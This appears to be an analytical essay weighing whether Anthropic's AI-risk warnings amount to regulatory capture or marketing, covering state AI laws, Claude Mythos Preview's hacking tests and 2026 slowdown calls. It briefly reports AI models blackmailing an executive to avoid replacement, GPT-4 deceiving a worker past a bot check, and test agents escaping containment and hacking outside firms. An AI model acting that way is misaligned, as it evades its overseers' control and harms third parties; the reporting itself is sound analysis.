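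Clark's remedies were mild compared with these fears. He wanted people in the industry to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and the public to demand information from companies like his. He said people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those anxious about AI systems with the wrong goals should force the companies to publish details about that. He did not ask for licences or limits on who may release a model. A suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", because he expected a crisis and wanted policies ready for it. But nothing he proposed in the essay would burden a small company more than it would burden Anthropic.

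### Sacks's accusation and his own investments

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day, 14 October. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was harming start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

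Amodei answered at more length a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said Anthropic preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal rule in their place, and the Senate had voted the ban down 99 to 1. Since Congress was slow, Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks before Clark published his essay. Amodei said the bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

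The point about customers is only a partial answer, because Sacks's phrase "startup ecosystem" covers competitors as well. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own large model is a competitor. The exemption is a better answer, if the law works as Amodei described.

Sacks's claim about who caused the state laws is hard to support. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that the states had passed more than 100 AI laws by December 2025, most of them about deepfakes or disclosure. Anthropic can hardly have been the main cause of all of these. Even with SB 53, Anthropic announced its support only in the last days of the legislative session, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). By then State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had based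 the text on a report that Newsom had commissioned from AI experts. But Anthropic may have had more influence in private, since Amodei says it helped shape the exemption early on.

Sacks, who made the accusation, had financial interests in AI himself. He was a special government employee, a temporary status, and kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In a September 2025 letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), senators complained that the White House had waived ethics restrictions so that he could hold investments in the industries he oversaw. Michigan Public reported that he had sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers "sham ethics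 waivers".

Sacks replied that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict among his firm's investments. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* reports that his lawyers made similar arguments against a New York Times investigation. He left the post in March 2026 to become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported.

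Sacks's holdings give readers reason to discount his accusation, just as Anthropic's revenue gives them reason to discount its warnings. An investor in hundreds of technology companies may well gain if states stop regulating AI. Sacks helped to shape the order Trump signed in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for that measure for months. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), had already questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, particularly when the companies making them stood to gain.

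### Whom the laws bind

The laws in dispute grew out of SB 1047, a California bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024 amid strong opposition from technology companies. Its narrower successor, SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety protocols. It also sets up a channel for reporting serious safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose such duties and the first to make developers hire an outside auditor every year. California added two laws on auditing in September 2026.

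| Law | Size threshold | Main duties | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models costing over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic was "ambivalent" |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | A high amount of training computation; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it |
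| New York RAISE Act (in force 2027) | $500 million in revenue, in the final version | Safety, transparency and reporting duties | Companies lobbied during the talks that removed an audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) | $500 million in revenue for the audit duty | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it; the trade group TechNet objected to the audits |
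| California SB 813 (signed 2026) | None, because taking part is voluntary | State framework for independent organisations that assess AI models | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it; the trade group BSA objected |
| California AB 1405 (signed 2026) | None for developers | State registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it |

Amodei used the word "ambivalent" in an August 2026 post, which The Code reproduced. His description of SB 53 was slightly too generous. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) explains that the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than a specified amount of computing power, and that those with revenue above $500 million have more detailed duties. A young company with no sales but enough money to train a very large model would therefore have some obligations, though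 few people would call a company with that much computing power small.

On the public record, Anthropic did nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the capture charge were right. It says it suggested the exemption, and it supported the Illinois audits, which only the largest developers must undergo. It had also been lukewarm about SB 1047, whose stronger duties would have made it a better barrier to competitors. However, the claim about the exemption is Anthropic's own, and early drafts or letters to legislators would be better evidence than Amodei's word.

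A cynic could answer that offering small firms an exemption is good tactics, since it removes the most sympathetic opponents and makes a bill easier to pass. Legislators can lower the threshold later. SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates every year, although nothing requires those updates to reach smaller firms. This version of the charge could be true, but it is hard to test because both sparing small firms and burdening them would count as evidence for it.

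### A two-million-dollar rule

Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. A company needs lawyers and engineers to write a safety protocol whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. The table uses an invented cost of $2 million a year to show how a rule with such costs would affect companies of different sizes.

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million |
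|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% of revenue | nothing |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the cost would take up a share of the smallest company's revenue 500 times larger than the share it takes of the biggest company's. That could decide whether the smallest company survives, and Stigler's theory predicts that an established firm would seek this situation. With the exemption, only the established firm pays. Some of its cost could still reach start-ups through the price of the models they buy. But if a $10 billion developer passed on all of its cost in proportion to sales, a start-up that spent $100,000 a year on the developer's models would pay about $20 more.

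The near-rival in the middle row, which has just crossed the threshold, has more reason to complain, because compliance takes 20 times as large a share of its revenue as of the leader's. But that share is still only 0.4 percent, and the $2 million is small compared with the cost of competing. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Two million dollars would be 0.2 percent of the cost of such a run. Compliance would have to cost $25 million a year to take 5 percent of the near-rival's revenue.

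Assuming a fixed cost probably exaggerates the leader's advantage, because a developer with many models has more for an auditor to examine. If several states imposed slightly different duties, a company would also pay more than once for much the same work. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds start-ups, has called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer". That would be a fair objection to rules that differ and cover everyone, but it has less force against the rules for the largest developers, since Illinois modelled its act largely on the California and New York laws (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

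The calculation changes if a company needs permission to release a model. If the near-rival depended on a single new product that would earn $500 million a year, a one-month wait for approval would postpone about $42 million of sales, roughly 20 times the assumed cost of compliance. A large developer with several models already on sale would keep earning while it waited. None of the state laws in the table requires such permission, but the licences Altman proposed in 2023 could have had this effect, and some of what Amodei has since asked of the federal government could too.

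### Testing before release, and models that anyone can download

In June 2026 Amodei set out his federal proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objected that he wanted the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the testing. This is a stronger case than Sacks had in October 2025, because a failed or delayed test could keep a competitor's product off the market. Its strength depends on where the government would set the threshold and who would pay for the tests. Amodei says he tries to slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, and he could show this by proposing that large developers or the state pay for the tests.

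The proposal matters most to open-weight developers, who publish the numerical parameters of a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. Anthropic keeps its parameters private and sells access, so free models compete with its products. A small laboratory that gives its model away may never reach the $500 million revenue threshold, while a company such as Meta would face the full duties because of its advertising income, even if its open model earned nothing.

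A test that every capable model must pass could also be harder for open models to pass, even if the rules don't mention them. The developer of a closed model can respond to a bad result by filtering dangerous requests, watching for misuse or withdrawing the model. An open-weight developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove many safeguards, so it would need to show that the model is safe without those safeguards. This gives closed developers a commercial advantage, but it could also follow from a real difference in danger. If a model could help someone make a weapon, being unable to withdraw it is a reason for stricter testing, whoever profits from the test.

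On 24 July 2026 a coalition of 25 companies published a letter supporting open weights, which Anthropic did not sign. After several days of accusations that the company was quietly lobbying for restrictions, Amodei wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Capital Brief reported that he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Even if his denial is accurate, open-weight developers may still worry, because a test their models can't pass would effectively ban those models. The signatories had commercial interests too. Amazon's cloud business, which joined later, rents out computers on which customers run open models.

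Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, accepted that large companies can comply with regulation more easily but thought that the public still benefits from it. He compared AI developers to restaurants, which must follow food safety rules that big chains can meet more easily than family businesses, and pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison supports having some rules but is less reassuring about competition, because opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model. If regulators removed one of five frontier developers, they would harm competition far more than by closing one of 3,000 restaurants.

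### Gaining from weak rules

Companies can gain from weak rules as well as from strict ones that keep competitors out. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to limit competition. One of these thought that developers did not yet want regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026.

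*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, supports the experts on this point. It describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for protection from competition in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. An opponent of regulation had good reason to stress the danger of barriers to entry, so the concession has some weight.

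Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, if Anthropic helped to write SB 53 and the law benefits the public, its influence was not capture, even if the company also gained. Deregulation can be capture too. Sacks's order might qualify if investors and developers persuaded the White House to remove state laws that protect people. Deciding either case requires judging whether the laws are good, which the two sides dispute.

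The researchers also asked how companies influence policy. Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials consider, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company might do this by insisting that regulation would let China win, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the model for a law. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten mentioned influence through academia, where researchers depend on companies for money and computing power. Nine pointed to companies withholding or selecting information, seven to the prestige of technical experts and executives, and seven to the media. The counts reflect what a small group thought important and don't measure how much each channel changed any law. Most interviewees did not think that companies had yet captured American AI policy.

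Clark's essay, Sacks's reply and the Center for AI Safety's statement were all agenda-setting in this sense, which, as Wei and colleagues stress, is not necessarily harmful. The risk comes from how much officials depend on the industry for their knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn to people with expertise, who in AI often work for the dominant companies.

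A former congressional staffer told the researchers that large companies may want a law that codifies what they already do, because they avoid new spending while competitors must meet the same standard. The state laws fit this description fairly well. Anthropic published a safety policy before California required one. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their own published frameworks. A developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. The fines are also small for a large company. Latham & Watkins (2026) give the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.01 and 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion.

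Legislators weakened California's SB 813 before companies praised it. Late in August 2026, they removed a proposed state commission on AI safety and provisions for minimum standards, and made clear that no developer has to undergo an audit. The remaining bill set up a voluntary system in which independent organisations may assess AI models. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the changes but still thought the bill premature. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that OpenAI announced its support in the hours before Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and that Anthropic had endorsed it the month before. Neither endorsement shows that the company asked for the cuts.

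*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a similar danger, that companies can present technical safety tools as proof of responsibility and so shift regulators' attention from legal duties to voluntary standards. The paper does not claim that the tools fail to protect anyone. A voluntary audit could likewise be useful in itself but harmful if legislators treat it as a reason not to require audits.

New York legislators passed an audit requirement, but negotiators dropped it after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU center. This looks more like regulatory capture by weakening a law than anything Anthropic did in California, though making the full case would require knowing which companies asked for the change and whether the governor would have insisted on it anyway.

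Illinois is the main counterexample to the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic simply want the weakest available rules, because both supported a bill there that required the country's first compulsory annual audit. The Springfield Business Journal reported TechNet's complaint that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The two developers may have calculated that an audit of whether they kept their own promises was an easy way to avoid something worse. The blog anintent reports, relying on another website, that OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. If so, OpenAI may have been more willing to accept audits than lawsuits. Its lobbying in 2025 for federal action against state laws also suggests that it would prefer one lenient national rule to several strict state ones.

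This evidence supports the suspicion that developers prefer rules they can easily comply with more than it supports the accusation that they use rules to destroy start-ups. That suspicion also applies to OpenAI and Google at least as well as to Anthropic.

### The political price

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it risked a lot of government business by annoying the president's adviser. In October 2025 it had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and was offering its models across the federal government for a dollar. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, saw the attack as escalating a frustration that had been building for months. If supporting state laws was likely to damage Anthropic's relations with its largest potential customer, its support was closer to a statement against interest than Sacks acknowledged.

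Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026. The dispute was over the limits the company had placed on military uses of its models, including mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over SB 53. It shows that Anthropic would accept a serious loss for some of its principles, but it is better evidence of the company's general character than of its motives for backing a particular law.

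Harm that a person suffers for taking a position is also weak evidence of motive unless the person expected it. Clark's surprise at the attack suggests that he had not expected any, at least in that form. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. By 2026 it knew that supporting state regulation would anger the administration, and it still supported the Illinois bill and the two new California ones. But OpenAI backed the same bills without a comparable quarrel, so by then supporting them may have done a company only modest harm.

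Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of corporate claims, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about the technology between people who expect AI to keep needing human supervision and people who expect it to start improving itself. He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but objects that their concern makes it seem acceptable for Anthropic and everyone else to build dangerous technology. Exempting small companies would not address this objection, which is about what the largest companies are doing.

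## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge that danger is advertised to sell the product

A company can profit from a warning without any change in the law if the warning makes people want its product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. Critics called this marketing. The case is a useful test of that charge because outsiders could check much of what Anthropic claimed.

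### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had already fixed both. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that hid the details but would later let anyone confirm that the company had known them.

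Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for defensive security work. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the restricted model on its own platform the same day. Its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), advertised the model as "a fundamentally new model class".

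Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests, was more restrained. It concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" and explained in a footnote that the company's safety policy had not required it to restrict the model. Many newspaper readers got a more frightening account. In the New York Times, Thomas Friedman called the decision to restrict the model a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving faster than expected, at least in this area.

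### How a warning could sell a model

Companies publish system cards voluntarily, though the cards can look like compulsory safety labels. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the frightening stories in them may be "the best advertising money can’t buy". Its example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model deceiving a human worker to get past an online test meant to stop bots. OpenAI did not mention the prompts and interventions that people had contributed, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari later retold the story in much the same form. The omission is a more serious complaint than bad timing, because readers who knew about the human help would have found the story less alarming.

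Clea Bourne (2023), in *AI Hype*, blames the public relations profession for much of the excitement about AI. She argues that its practitioners act as cheerleaders, and that the latest phase of hype uses end-of-the-world scenarios to create a climate of fear. She is also concerned about the promotion of AI as humanity's inevitable future. Together, fear and inevitability can help sell AI, since a customer who believes a dangerous technology is coming anyway may want it before competitors or criminals get it.

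Project Glasswing fits this account well. Anthropic presented the model's abilities as both the danger and the remedy, because a model that can break into software can also help the software's owners repair it. A bank that believed the warning had a good reason to want the model. Anthropic also wrote that these abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, a conclusion that suits the interests of an American AI company.

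David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, also says that its alarming findings appear alongside its product launches. He cites the 2025 blackmail study, in which AI models in a fictional company threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic did first report this behaviour at a launch, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that May, but system cards are meant to come out with their models. The fuller study, which also covered other companies' models, followed about a month later.

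Frequent launches also make such matches likely by chance. With a launch about every five weeks, as in autumn 2026, 40 percent of randomly timed studies would fall within a week of one. Launches were rarer in 2025, so a match then was somewhat stronger evidence. A proper test of Sacks's claim would list all of Anthropic's safety studies, including the reassuring ones, and check whether the alarming ones fell closer to launches than the rest.

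### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, a post by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

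AISI's main test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. An AI model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported the first success on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower.

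| Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May report | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated | none |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, however, suggests a real improvement.

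The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the model network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

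AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take an expert. In February 2026 it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. It also could not measure exactly how far above the trend Mythos Preview was, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time.

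### The case that Mythos was ordinary progress

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published soon after the announcement, Gary Marcus wrote that to some degree "we were played". He objected that the tested system had a standard protection switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still accepted the demonstration as proof that better regulation and technical defences were needed. *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, argued that many smaller models were just as capable.

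The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic had already credited its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 serious unknown flaws. On one well-known hacking benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 66.6 percent, a gain Newport considered solid but incremental.

The comparison with smaller models is weaker than it looks. It rests largely on an experiment by AISLE, a security start-up, which gave the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview had to find such code within a large program. AISLE acknowledged this limit in its report, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Newport's essay.

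In May, Marcus made a different argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, basing this on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. He also complained that a popular chart of AI progress counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded half the time, which is weak evidence of reliability.

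Epoch AI, the research group behind that index, then built a version of it from about 15 hacking benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this version, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Marcus and Epoch AI can both be right, because a model can be close to trend in general ability and far ahead in one skill. Marcus's figure is good evidence against the view that Mythos showed superintelligence was near, but it does little to rebut Anthropic's announcement, which was about hacking.

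Epoch AI was less sure about the claim that attracted the most attention, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws. Finding a flaw is a different skill from working out how to exploit it, and nearly all the benchmarks measured exploitation. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given many organisations a large budget to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than older tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's hacking abilities were more than hype, and that releasing the model widely would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

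### Accurate claims can still be advertising

The essay *Against credulous AI hype*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats model releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors, but adds that this does not make everything in them false. AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview scored three out of ten, are good evidence of what the model could do. They are not evidence of why Anthropic publicised it, because the model would have scored the same whether the company was sincere or cynical.

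Outside testing makes exaggeration riskier for a company. If Anthropic expected AISI to publish its own results, a false claim about hacking would have risked embarrassment within weeks. That puts the case closer to the last row of the earlier table, where false warnings carry a penalty and so a warning counts for more. But this applies only to claims that somebody can test, and AISI did not test Anthropic's prediction that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread.

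A mild version of the marketing charge is therefore right. Anthropic described a danger in a way that made its product attractive, and it had a business reason to do so. The stronger accusation, that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated the danger, does not fit the evidence on exploiting flaws well. It is more plausible about the impression left by the count of thousands of flaws, because nobody has shown how many an older model would have found with the same budget.

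### What Anthropic gave up by restricting the model

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company interested only in sales would have sold Mythos to everyone. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Whether withholding Mythos was such a signal depends on how much it cost Anthropic.

Suppose that restricting a model costs a company F in lost profit and brings it publicity worth B. A company that believes the model is dangerous also puts a value of D on preventing the harm it expects, including harm to its own reputation, so it restricts the model if B + D is greater than F. A cynical company that sees no harm to prevent restricts the model only if B is greater than F. The two companies therefore act differently only when F is greater than B but less than B + D.

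Suppose, using invented figures, that the publicity from restricting a model is worth $100 million and the harm prevented is worth $500 million. If restriction costs $300 million in profit, a company that believes its own warning restricts the model, and one that doesn't sells it. If restriction costs only $50 million, both companies restrict the model, so outsiders can't tell from the decision what either believes.

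The cost to Anthropic may have been fairly low. It could still charge some of the world's richest companies for access, and its other models stayed on sale. The free use also worked as a trial for customers who would later pay, and providing $100 million of use at list prices probably costs Anthropic less than $100 million. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it might not have been able to serve the model to everyone anyway.

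On the other hand, the restrictions lasted longer than a publicity stunt would need. On 6 October 2026, six months after the announcement, Anthropic still required security professionals to qualify for access to its models' advanced hacking abilities, through an expanded programme with three tiers. This could reflect continued worry about misuse or a sensible way to sell a specialised product, and the programme would probably look much the same in either case. The restriction may also have been right whatever the motive, a view the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

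Anthropic's total revenue can't show whether the warning helped sales, because the company was selling other models at the same time. It would be better to compare the Glasswing partners with similar companies that had no access. If the partners' spending on all Anthropic products rose much faster than the other companies' spending after April, the restricted launch probably helped sales, though the model's usefulness could explain the difference as well as the warning could. Sales records could show whether staff used the warning to win customers, and how many willing buyers the company turned away. Investors mattered more as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and its private presentations to them could show whether it described the restriction as lost income or as proof of its lead over competitors.

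Proof that Anthropic profited would not show that it had planned to. Its internal forecasts would be better evidence of intent, especially those from before 24 February, when its staff began using an early version of the model. If Anthropic had planned a general release and cut its sales forecast after seeing the hacking results, it gave up money it had expected to earn. The restriction cost it much less if it had never planned to sell the model widely that spring.

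## Employees and company heads call for a slowdown, July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, people at the frontier developers began to ask for a slower pace of development across the industry, which could cost the companies far more than withholding a single product, Mythos Preview. An accident made these calls more urgent. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

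Over the next eight weeks, more than a thousand employees, a researcher who had just resigned and a chief executive each called for a slowdown. Some critics accused even the researcher of being part of the companies' campaign, which suggests that their distrust did not depend only on who employed the speaker.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In automated AI development, or recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors.

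The employees were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they wanted the option of one, with an outside party to support it when the time came.

Signatories had to work for a frontier developer, so readers could hardly miss their affiliation. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The total had reached 1,224 by the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and endorsed the letter himself.

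The letter also came partly from management. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Employees therefore took little risk at work by signing. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, still found it striking that staff of such bitter rivals agreed. But because all 1,134 people signed one text, which one of the employers helped write, their signatures are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be.

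The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any company from slowing down alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If every company slows, each keeps its position and gains time for safety work, but a company that slows alone loses customers while the others keep building. This is a good reason to ask a government for help. It is also a convenient one, because it lets people call for a slowdown without giving anything up until their competitors do. Some signatories seem to have been thinking about much more than market share. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

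### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He wanted a pause. He complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure around it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not say the work was fake.

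Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that none of it had vested, or become his to keep, so he had nothing more to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He left two months before the vesting date, which would have been in early November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Coxon could not have known the trading date or the share price when he resigned, but he could have known that a public share sale was likely, since Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted draft paperwork for one.

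His resignation is therefore much closer to a statement against interest than the letter was. He may have gained in other ways, such as fame or a future in advocacy. His remark about equity covered only Anthropic, so it leaves open whether he kept any shares from his time at OpenAI.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day and more than 150 million the day after, according to Fortune (2026). Current Anthropic staff publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found the replies from people still at the company more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's support may have made the warning more credible as a report of what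 insiders believe, but it also made Coxon harder to see as the company's opponent.

### Amodei's essay

Four days after Coxon's post, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Another was that he thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

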